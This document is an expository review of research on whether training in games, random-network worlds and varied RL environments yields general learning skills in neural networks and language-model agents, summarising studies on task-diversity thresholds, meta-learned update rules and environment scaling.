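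A model that played against an opponent making random moves did not improve, and models that played against a fixed opponent stopped improving once they had learned to exploit it. Imitating 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average to 39.7%, an improvement about half as large as the one from self-play.

Liu and colleagues propose that the model learned methods from the games and applied them to mathematics. For example, it learned to consider folding and calling as separate cases in poker, and it also split equations into cases. Late in training, this method appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematical solutions they examined. But the model's earlier training data could have included many worked solutions that split problems into cases, so the games may have taught it to use a method it already had.

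Comparing different starting models supports that explanation:

| Starting model | Before | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

The first three had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and they gained most. The last two had already received further training, in DeepSeek's case on reasoning, and gained little. Llama had the lowest starting score and plenty of room to improve, so a ceiling on the tests can't explain its small gain. If training on the games produced new reasoning skills, one would expect it to help Llama more. However, the models' pretraining data also differed, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

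Later work also suggests that training on games can improve mathematical reasoning. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models on records of a search that ranks possible moves. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but the benefit depended on the model and how it was set up to reason. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that rewarding only the result gives the same reward to a trick that works in a single game as to a method that works anywhere. It therefore adds rewards for abstract reasoning and for reasoning that develops during the game, and reports substantial gains in mathematics.

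The most direct test would be to train a network with random weights on these games in the same way, but this would not be feasible. The network would produce meaningless text and almost never make a legal move, so it would have nothing to learn from. The pretrained model already had the language, the mathematics and probably much of the reasoning, and the games rewarded it for using them.

### Learning a rule for learning

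An artificial world might also teach a system how to learn. Ordinary RL algorithms are written by people. DQN, a standard one, trains a network to estimate the future reward from each action. In DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, a second neural network called the teacher does the algorithm's job. It works in a loop:

1. An agent plays a game, and the teacher reads its actions, rewards and predictions.
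2. The teacher sets targets for what the agent should do and predict, and the agent's weights move towards them.
3. The system calculates how changing the teacher would have changed the agent's reward, and adjusts the teacher to increase it.

At the end, the researchers freeze the teacher and use it to train new agents from scratch. Success therefore means that the teacher's learning rule carries over to new games, though each agent still has to learn its own game.

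DiscoRL's teachers learned from games that people had designed. One version, Disco57, used 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, used 103 games. Oh and colleagues present the resulting rules as state of the art. Disco103 occupied 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours. Human-designed games contain a lot of human judgement, since people choose goals worth pursuing and difficulties a player can overcome. DiscoRL therefore can't show whether a good learning rule needs such games.

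Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, tested this by replacing them with random neural networks. Each game's state is a list of 32 numbers, and the agent has four actions and 128 steps. One random network determines how the state changes, so the rules themselves differ between games, whereas procedurally generated game benchmarks usually vary only the levels. The reward for each step is

r = −½ · [action differs from the anchor's] + ½ · f(next state)

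The anchor is a random network that picks an action in each state, and the bracket equals 1 when the agent picks a different one. f is another random network that gives the next state a score between −1 and 1. If f is 0.4, an agent that picked the anchor's action gets 0.2, and one that picked a different action gets −0.3. Picking a different action can still be worthwhile if it leads to better states later.

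Gaspard kept only the random games in which an algorithm closely related to DQN learned to beat simple patterns of action, and then chose 16 of them. The selection of worlds therefore depended on an algorithm that people had designed.

The trained teacher did better than an untrained one on all 26 games in the evaluation: the 16 training games, four other generated games and six that people had designed. This was a low bar, because on the generated games the untrained teacher's agents did no better than random play. DQN beat GREMLIN on every game except one of the four new generated ones. GREMLIN closed between 88 and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN on the groups of generated games, including 96% on the new ones. On the human-designed games it closed much less of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, as these average scores show:

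| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed by GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 | 65% |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 | 62% |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 | 37% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 | 19% |

The gains were also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's five agents scored nearly as well as DQN, while the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule's average.

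Gaspard suggests that the random worlds may lack some of the problems that human-designed games pose. The random worlds give a reward at every step and always end after 128 steps. In Acrobot, a player has to swing a jointed arm back and forth to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal. After 500,000 training steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the goal, though four out of five had learned to reach it by 4 million.

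The comparison does not show that human-designed games make better teachers, because GREMLIN's agents trained for about 225 million steps in total, whereas Disco57 took roughly 34 billion to find its best rule. DiscoRL's agents were also larger and learned from images, so the step counts are not directly comparable. Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six human-designed games in this test, which used small agents and far less practice than DiscoRL's own evaluation. Gaspard trained only one teacher and had no budget to vary the design, so nobody knows how often the method would work or which part of it mattered. The experiment does establish that at least one set of meaningless worlds contained something useful about how to learn.

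### What artificial worlds leave out

Cellular automata, like the simulators, can't teach facts about anything they don't contain. When Lee and colleagues switched their models to text, they had to replace the layers that read and produce tokens, because nothing in the automata corresponded to words. But skills can carry over, such as finding the relevant earlier item, inferring a hidden rule or adjusting behaviour to rewards.

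Even ways of working often depend on facts. A mechanic narrows down a fault quickly by knowing which parts fail most often, and no abstract puzzle teaches that. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed web text from the later training, leaving only code and mathematics, the benefit of their bracket warm-up almost vanished. So a skill learned in an artificial world may also need suitable later training material before it helps.

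Lee and colleagues hope eventually to pretrain models entirely on artificial data and then add a small, carefully chosen set of texts to supply meaning. Forgetting is an obstacle to this plan, because Stern and colleagues found that models began to lose what they had learned from automata and brackets as soon as training on text began. Mixing a little artificial data into every batch prevented this, but it did not reliably make the models better at language.

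## How many tasks it takes before a general method replaces memorising

Artificial worlds can supply any number of tasks, so researchers have used them to measure how many tasks a network must train on before it stops relying on memorised answers. Ngo's capacity argument implies that such a point exists, since a network can memorise only a limited number of solutions.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each memorised solution takes up 100 units of a network's capacity, while a single general method that solves every task takes up 1,000,000.

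| Tasks | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Beyond 10,000 tasks, the general method needs fewer units than memorising. But a real network might not switch at that point, because its size also matters, and the illustration ignores that. A network with 500,000 units couldn't hold the general method, so it would memorise 5,000 tasks and fail at the rest. One with a billion units could memorise 10 million tasks, so it would be under no pressure to save space when there were only 10,000.

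The illustration also leaves out training time. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) studied a small network learning five puzzles, some of which appeared more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the number of 1s among three particular bits of a 32-bit string was odd or even. Its skill at a puzzle stayed near zero for a long time and then rose steeply. According to their formula, the time before this rise is inversely proportional to how often the puzzle appears. The fifth most common puzzle appeared about a thirteenth as often as the most common one, so it should take about 13 times as long to learn. A developer who stops training early may therefore miss an ability that was about to appear.

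Finally, training may never produce the general method, as in the toy web shop where the top result was right for 90% of orders. The arithmetic is a reason to expect a threshold, but we can find it only by experiment.

### Baxter's bound

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studied how a learner benefits from facing many related tasks from one source, such as recognising different handwritten characters. A slightly tilted "A" is still an "A", and the same is true of other letters, so a way of correcting for tilt would help with every character. The learner can discover such a shared feature only by training on several characters.

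In Baxter's neural-network version, shared layers with W weights turn each input into k features, and each task has its own small output layer that combines those features. With n training tasks, and the desired accuracy held fixed, the number of examples of each task that is enough for reliable learning is

m = O(k + W/n)

The O means "up to a constant factor". The examples needed to learn the shared layers are spread across all the tasks, while each task needs its own examples to learn its output layer. If k is 10 and W is 10,000, the expression in brackets is 10,010 for one task, 110 for 100 tasks and 11 for 10,000 tasks. Once the network has good features, a new task needs only O(k) examples. But for the features to be reliable on new tasks, the number of training tasks must grow in proportion to W.

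In an experiment that Baxter cites, a program used 400 Japanese characters to learn a measure of similarity between characters, then used that measure to learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee covers only average performance on new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. If the average error on new tasks is 2%, up to a tenth of them could still have an error of 20%. The bound also doesn't guarantee that good shared features exist or that training will find them. Baxter proposes searching for them by gradient descent, which may stop at a local minimum. The bound falls smoothly as tasks are added, so it doesn't predict a sudden switch from memorising to a general method.

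### The switch in a regression problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did find a switch. Each of their tasks is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network sees eight random inputs, x, and an output:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise

This is like working out the prices of eight products from receipts that show only the quantities and a slightly inaccurate total. The network sees up to 16 examples with the same hidden list and predicts each output from the examples before it, which is a form of in-context learning.

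The researchers chose M hidden lists at random and trained a transformer on those alone, with fresh inputs and noise every time. They then tested it on new lists from the same random source. The problem is simple enough that mathematicians know the best possible predictor in each case, so the researchers could check which one the network resembled.

**The ideal memoriser** knows all M training lists and assumes that the hidden list is one of them. It gives each a weight according to how well it fits the examples so far, then takes the weighted average:

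ŵ = Σ wᵢ · exp(−eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here eᵢ is the sum of squared errors that list wᵢ makes on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. A list with a total squared error of 1 gets about 55 times as much weight as one with a total of 3. No predictor does better than this one on the training tasks. But on a new task, it can only take a weighted average of its stored lists, which don't include the right one.

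**Ridge regression** ignores the training lists and calculates an answer from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs seen so far, y holds the outputs, and the term σ²I stops the method from fitting the noise too closely. The method is the best possible predictor for new lists from the same source.

With up to about 64 training lists, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing as well as possible on familiar lists and badly on new ones. As the number of lists rose, its predictions gradually moved towards those of ridge regression.

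To test whether there was a definite threshold, the researchers kept the number of lists fixed and trained on more examples of each one. With 16,384 lists or fewer, the extra training strengthened memorising, but with 32,768 or more it brought the network closer to ridge regression, even though the network saw no additional lists. The threshold therefore lies between those two numbers. At 32,768 lists, the standard training run contained about 3,900 sequences for each list, so the network had plenty of opportunity to memorise the lists.

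### Why the network gives up a better training score

This switch is surprising because the memoriser has the lowest possible error on the training tasks. Above the threshold, the network learns a method that works for new lists but has slightly higher training error, so training error alone can't explain the switch.

The network does something more sophisticated than memorise the lists imprecisely for lack of capacity. Imprecise memories might happen to cover new lists too, so Raventós and colleagues compared the network with a blurred version of the ideal memoriser, using the amount of blur that worked best on new lists. The network still did better. They suspect that training has some built-in preference for simpler solutions. Deliberately adding such a preference, by pushing all the weights towards zero, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

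Capacity has some effect on the threshold. A smaller transformer switched to a general method somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 lists, and making it wider or deeper raised that number. This fits the illustration, since a larger network can memorise more before it needs a general method. But widening the standard transformer made no difference, so bigger networks do not always need more tasks.

Below the threshold, the small transformer first moved towards ridge regression, the general method, and then away from it, towards the memoriser. With four times as many lists, it took roughly twice as long to reach its closest point to ridge regression. Above the threshold, the transformer kept approaching ridge regression throughout training, even when training lasted four times as long.

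The result also bears on Ngo's picture of training as a downhill walk, because enough variety in the training lists apparently changes which valley of the loss landscape a network ends up in. Networks trained on many lists ended up in the same valley as networks that received a new list every time. A region of higher loss separated that valley from the networks trained on fewer than 8,192 lists.

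Raventós and colleagues then tried a harder problem, with longer lists and a larger transformer. The threshold roughly doubled each time the length did, from about 16,000 tasks for lists of eight numbers to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The space of possible lists grows exponentially with length, and a memoriser would need examples from a large part of it to do well on new lists. This is the most encouraging result for getting generality from a limited set of tasks, though it covers only three lengths of one kind of problem.

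It's not clear how to apply these numbers to language models, because nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them. But more data isn't a substitute for more tasks, because below the threshold, more examples of the same tasks made the network worse at new tasks.

### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found a similar change with images. They made many tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they chose one random way to mix the pixels and applied it to every image, then shuffled the labels, so every 3 might be labelled 7. The scrambled images would look like noise to a person, but images of the same digit still have something in common. They gave a transformer a series of scrambled images with their labels, and it had to label the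 next one.

The researchers also trained a simpler network that saw only one image at a time and so could not learn from examples. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as the illustration assumes for memorising. However large it was, it could not handle a new scramble.

The transformer's behaviour depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them and labelled familiar images correctly without needing examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but still failed on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough transformer learned a general way to learn from examples, and it improved with each example even on tasks it had never seen.

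Network size therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments. Kirsch and colleagues needed a large network to get generality, while larger versions of Raventós and colleagues' small transformer needed more tasks before they generalised. Both results can be true because a network has to be big enough to carry out the general method at all, and any capacity beyond that lets it go on memorising for longer.

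Memory capacity mattered more than the number of weights. A transformer can look back at every example in the sequence, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, has to compress them into a short list of numbers. After 99 examples of a new scramble, the transformer labelled 74% of digits correctly and the LSTM 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. Designs with very different numbers of weights did about equally well when they could store the same amount of information about the examples.

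### When training gets stuck

Kirsch and colleagues' transformer often made almost no progress for a long time. In one run, the error hardly moved for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the network picked up small regularities in the training data and became slightly worse at new tasks. Someone watching the scores at that stage might well have concluded that the method didn't work.

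Adding tasks increased the time networks needed to learn to learn. When training stopped after 50,000 steps, networks with too few tasks had memorised them, and those with too many were still stuck. Only networks with an intermediate number of tasks had learned to learn. More variety therefore isn't always better when training time is limited.

Larger batches, which average over more tasks before each weight update, shortened the wait, and so did making the tasks look less varied. The wait disappeared when the researchers left the labels in one fixed order for part of each batch. The network memorised that order and then learned the general method. The small regression transformer went in the opposite order, approaching the general method first and memorising afterwards.

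This is good evidence for Ngo's distinction between what scores best and what training can reach. The general method was available in every case, but the network reached it quickly only if it had something easy to learn on the way. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that many natural sources of data, including language, contain such easy material. Chan and colleagues' result is consistent with this, since their network learned both to memorise and to use the general method when a few characters were very common and most were rare.

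### Levels in video games

Games allow a similar measurement for reinforcement learning agents. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games that generate their own levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game, always for 200 million steps, and tested them on unseen levels.

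In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. The number of training levels needed to close this gap varied by game and was as high as 10,000.

Beyond a certain number of training levels, many agents also scored better on those levels as more were added. This is unusual, because a larger set of labelled examples is normally harder for a network to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think that large sets act as a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others. If so, general skills speed up learning on the training levels, so training rewards them directly, which it did not do in the regression problem.

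The researchers also showed that a fixed set of levels can make agents seem more capable than they are. Their agents played the same sequence of levels every time, moving on only after completing a level, which roughly imitates the Atari games long used as a test. The agents became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But when the levels came in random order, it became clear that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

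When trained on 500 levels, larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. A small network of a type common in Atari research almost completely failed to learn. Extra capacity evidently does more than help networks memorise.

### Billions of tasks in XLand

AdA, the later agent trained in XLand, was trained on a far larger scale. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules for combining objects, so two objects that came close might vanish and be replaced by others. The rules varied between tasks and were often hidden from the agent, so it had to experiment, remember what happened and do better on the next attempt. It got up to six attempts at each task in training, and its weights stayed fixed at test time.

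AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of new tasks from the same generator. On 30 tasks designed by people, it improved about as quickly as human players.

The team compared training on a pool of 200 million tasks with training on a pool of 25 billion. The larger pool improved results on new tasks, especially those the agent found hardest, and larger networks benefited more. The team suggests this is because large networks overfit more easily to the smaller pool. They tested only two pool sizes, so they could not identify a threshold.

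The pools are also less varied than these totals suggest. The larger one combines 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games (a game is a goal plus its rules), so many of its tasks share a world or a game. It was still much too big to memorise. The main single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, and each attempt took at least 75 steps, so it can have practised at most about 5% of the tasks.

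Three other things influenced the results:

- **Curriculum.** Agents did much better when the system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard than when it chose at random. The best method estimated the agent's regret, as PAIRED did, and kept returning to tasks where it was high.
- **Size and memory.** Transformers with up to 265 million weights kept improving, particularly when they had several attempts. A longer memory helped too, while a plain recurrent network failed to adapt.
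- **Complexity.** Making the network larger helped less when the worlds were simple. The team suggests that a simple environment can therefore limit what a large network learns.

The number of tasks in a pool does not mean much unless we also know how training tasks are selected from it. An agent trained on poorly chosen tasks from a pool of 25 billion may learn less than one trained on well-chosen tasks from a smaller pool.

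We can't tell from the more recent SIMA 2 how many game tasks an agent needs before a general method replaces memorising, because nobody can separate the effect of its training in games from the effect of the text its language model was trained on.

### What a competent agent must contain

Theory also suggests that an agent needs more than separate tricks to achieve a wide enough set of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent competent at enough goals must contain a model of its world. In the theorem, this model is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. People also use "world model" for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

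The proof uses the agent's choices to work out the probabilities in its environment. Suppose a web shop refuses one order in ten at random, and an experimenter who doesn't know this asks the agent to place 100 orders. The agent's first click commits it to aiming for either at most k refusals or more than k. A competent agent will choose "more than 3" when k is 3, and "at most 20" when k is 20. Its choice changes at around k = 10, so the experimenter can infer the refusal rate. The same method works for every action and state, so the agent's choices reveal the whole set of probabilities.

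The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. The error in the recovered estimate P̂ is then at most

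|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 subgoals gives an estimate of the 0.1 refusal rate that is off by at most 0.045. With up to 1,001 subgoals, the maximum error falls to 0.014, so longer goals require a more accurate model.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next step. Its choices can be perfect and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. A million one-step tasks could therefore require less knowledge of the world than a few long ones. Competence at about n well-chosen goals is enough for the main proof, so the kind of task matters more here than the number.

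The assumptions are strict, but the result seems to hold even when some of them fail. In a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random. For the theorem to apply to an agent that acts partly at random, the agent must achieve more than half the best possible success rate, and the model recovered from its choices is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that agents only need to be competent at a much smaller class of goals.

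Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a world model. This is true in the limited sense that the agent's behaviour contains the information in such a model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, since an experimenter could recover the probabilities from the table. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a general method has replaced memorising.

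They also suggest that the theorem could explain how intelligence arose in nature without any special role for social life or scarce food. But the theorem only describes what a successful agent must contain. It doesn't show whether evolution or training will produce one, so Ngo's question about easy paths remains open.

### How far the general method reaches

The new tasks in these experiments mostly came from the same source as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports a harder test, again with regression. Each hidden list of numbers can be treated as a direction in space, and training covered only some directions. When training covered a small region, the transformers did well only within it. Given few examples there, they even beat the ideal predictor for the full range of directions, because their predictions built in the fact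 that the answer lay in that region. When training covered a large enough region, the transformers switched to a method that worked in every direction.

The outcome depended on how similar the tasks were as well as how many there were, so thousands of similar tasks are not equivalent to the same number of varied ones. The switch also appeared in problems where the output was not a simple weighted sum. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers consistently moved from memorising to generalising as tasks became more diverse, both in regression and in problems about drawing balls from urns, so such thresholds are evidently not specific to one experiment. However, a transformer that had learned to handle every direction had still learned only how to do regression.

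Kirsch and colleagues tested their transformer on other collections of images after training it only on scrambled digits. This table shows its accuracy after 99 examples, alongside that of a network trained in the ordinary way on the same examples:

| Images | Transformer | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters | 53.4% | 37.9% |
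| Colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| House numbers in photographs | 14.6% | 10.2% |

Learning carried over well to clothing and Japanese characters, which come as small grey images much like the digits, but hardly at all to photographs. Ordinary training also failed on photographs, so 99 examples may be too few for a learner that starts with no knowledge of them. Accuracy on animals and vehicles rose to about 45% when the researchers first passed the images through a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, which supplied knowledge that no number of scrambled digits could have.

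AdA had a similar gap despite billions of training tasks. One human-designed task required players to use one object as a tool to move another. People could do this but AdA could not, and the Adaptive Agents Team notes that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

The world-model theorem is also limited to new goals in a world whose rules stay the same. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changed rules requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose a shop's bestsellers always carry a gold badge. An agent can pursue any goal in that shop if it knows that badges and high sales go together. If the owner starts handing out badges at random, the agent also needs to know that the sales caused the badges.

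The thresholds are therefore real, but passing one gives generality only within a family of related tasks. A few thousand scrambles of the same digits were enough to teach a network to handle new scrambles, and 10,000 levels were enough for new levels of the same game. Neither result shows how many tasks a network would need to handle a different game.

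## Whether different rules matter more than more tasks

A network that passes one of these thresholds can handle new tasks from a familiar family. Zhang and colleagues proposed going further through environment scaling, which means adding environments with different rules. Several teams' experiments on language-model agents and robots in 2025 and 2026 help test whether this works.

### Moving an agent to another environment

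In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train models with 3 and 7 billion weights in five environments. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts items as in the game Minecraft in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld, and acts in a simple grid world in BabyAI.

Skills carried over well between tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached by training on hard tasks.

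Skills carried over much less between environments. This table shows the same model's scores before training and after training in a single environment:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
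| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training raised the score by 41 points in the environment where it took place and by 3.4 points in the other four.

Although the average is small, some scores changed a lot. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, since both environments depend on searching. The untrained agent tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, while the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score by almost two thirds. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

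Xi and colleagues also trained agents in several environments one after another. An agent that moved from WebShop to TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained there alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed. Agents trained on all five environments in sequence did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them. An agent can evidently learn new environments without forgetting much about the old ones.

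Training in a second environment had mixed effects on how well the agent did in environments it had never practised in. Training on BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. Agents that trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than agents that trained in the opposite order. Five environments are too few to tell whether a large collection would work better, but in this experiment new rules were a much bigger obstacle than harder tasks.

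### Spreading the same number of problems more widely

To isolate the effect of variety, an experiment has to keep the number of problems fixed. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, did this with four kinds of programming problem, all written by a language model:

- **Induction:** write a program that fits a description and some examples.
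- **Deduction:** work out what a given program will output.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes a program produce a given output.
- **Fuzzing:** find an input that makes a program fail a test.

One model was trained on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems of each kind. Both were then tested on mathematics, which was not part of this RL training, and the model trained on varied problems did significantly better. On new programming problems, it solved slightly fewer on the first attempt but more within ten attempts.

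Training on the 20,000 varied problems also led to better results on the mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real problems from programming contests, with two different starting models. Adding more real problems helped little. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance still levelled off early in training.

This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test, and it favours variety. But one kind of problem may account for most of the benefit. Predicting a program's output by hand is a lot like calculation, so 20,000 deduction problems alone might have helped with mathematics as much as the mixture did. Induction was the only environment tested on its own, so the comparison can't rule this out.

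A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand, each a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers. The problems include sorting lists, solving Sudoku and finding integrals. The researchers set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on up to 256 of the others. Scores on the unseen environments improved consistently as the number of training environments grew.

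Each environment also adjusts its difficulty. In the sorting environment, for example, the model begins with short lists. Once it sorts 90% of the longest ones correctly, the program adds longer lists and eventually drops the shortest. With a fixed range of difficulty, the model either ran out of useful problems or wasted much of its training on problems that were too hard.

Zeng and colleagues then trained on all 400 environments, starting from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already had more than 20,000 processor-hours of RL. Its average score across six tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training instead added only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computation. The two runs differed in the difficulty of their problems and the supply of new ones as well as in variety, so the comparison doesn't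 show how much of the gain came from variety.

All 400 environments also work the same way, with the model reading a problem and writing an answer. Success on unseen puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model could learn to use an unfamiliar tool.

### The same tasks with different software around them

The experiments in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* come closer to varying the rules alone. They use the same set of about 13,500 computer tasks throughout but vary the harness, which determines what the agent observes and how it acts. For instance, one harness gives the tools their usual names, while another gives them meaningless names and adds decoy tools that do nothing.

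The researchers made three versions of each of five parts of the harness: the instructions, the tools, the form of the observations, the handling of past messages and the working procedure. These combine into 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. The researchers chose 18 in which every pair of versions from two different parts appears exactly twice, so an agent can encounter every such pair without training on all 243.

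They gave each group of agents the same amount of training, then tested them on 18 other combinations and on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, which none of them had trained with. These are the results of the smaller of two models on one set of new tasks:

| Harnesses in training | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 18 chosen at random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
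| 18 chosen for balance | 52.8 | 45.4 |

Most of the improvement came from going from one harness to three. Training on all 243 harnesses produced worse results than training on the balanced 18, even though the full set included the test combinations. With a fixed amount of training, more harnesses meant less practice with each.

The smaller model averaged 29.8 across three sets of tasks and both kinds of test after training with one harness, and 39.0 after training with the balanced set. The larger model averaged 37.3 and 42.8, respectively. With a different RL algorithm, the smaller model gained only 3 points. The variety barely lowered performance under the original harness, where the larger model's score on one set of tasks fell from 59.8 to 59.6.

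Here, changing what the agents could observe and do improved their performance under new rules, without any new tasks. But the agents were still doing the same kind of computer work, so they became less dependent on a particular interface rather than competent in new subjects.

### Fitting environments to the learner

Some environments may be more useful to a particular agent than others. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted existing environments to an agent's weaknesses. A language model analyzes the agent's attempts at a task, identifies where the agent goes wrong and writes a change to the environment. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the change might hide the mug in a drawer, so that the agent has to search for it, or shorten the description of the room. The system then runs the agent again and keeps the change only if the new version is challenging and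 solvable. The original test of success stays in place.

The agent initially solved 47.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing bugs in real programs. With 300 environments fitted to its weaknesses, this rose to 54.8%, compared with 52.1% for 300 original environments and 50.4% for 300 that another system had generated. At 300 environments, the score was still rising with the fitted kind but had flattened out with the other two.

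A program turned these agents' experience into 15 short written skills, such as running the tests before submitting a fix, and gave those to the same model without changing its weights. The same approach worked in ALFWorld, where the largest gain came on unfamiliar types of task. Agents succeeded at 70.4% of these with skills from fitted environments, compared with 61.4% with skills from the original ones. On familiar types, the figures were 66.2% and 63.3%. Fitting the environments therefore helped agents with unfamiliar types of task, at least when they learned through written skills. In a smaller experiment with ordinary RL, fitted environments raised success on familiar types from 81.4% to 87.9%, but success on unfamiliar types fell slightly, from 89.6% to 88.8%.

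### Varied solutions

Training examples can also vary in how they solve a problem. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, compared this kind of variety with variety in environments. They first trained a small model to imitate worked solutions to puzzles from either 16 or 399 of the RLVE environments. One or more larger "teacher" models had written the solutions. The researchers then trained the small model with RL on a different collection of puzzles and counted how many unseen puzzles it solved at least once in 64 attempts.

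Increasing the number of environments from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 percentage points. Using twelve teachers instead of one, with the same number of solutions, added about 18 points. With twelve teachers, the extra environments added less than half a point. The number of environments may have mattered so little because every model afterwards practised on the same new puzzles, which could have supplied much of the variety missing from its earlier training.

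Zhang, Wu and Li suggest that varied solutions help because they give RL more problems with the mixture of successes and failures it needs. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem and makes G attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

Suppose two models both solve 50% of problems on average and make eight attempts at each problem. One always solves the same half and never solves the rest, so it learns nothing, because its eight attempts at any problem all get the same result. If the other has an even chance on every attempt, it gets a mix of successes and failures on 99% of problems.

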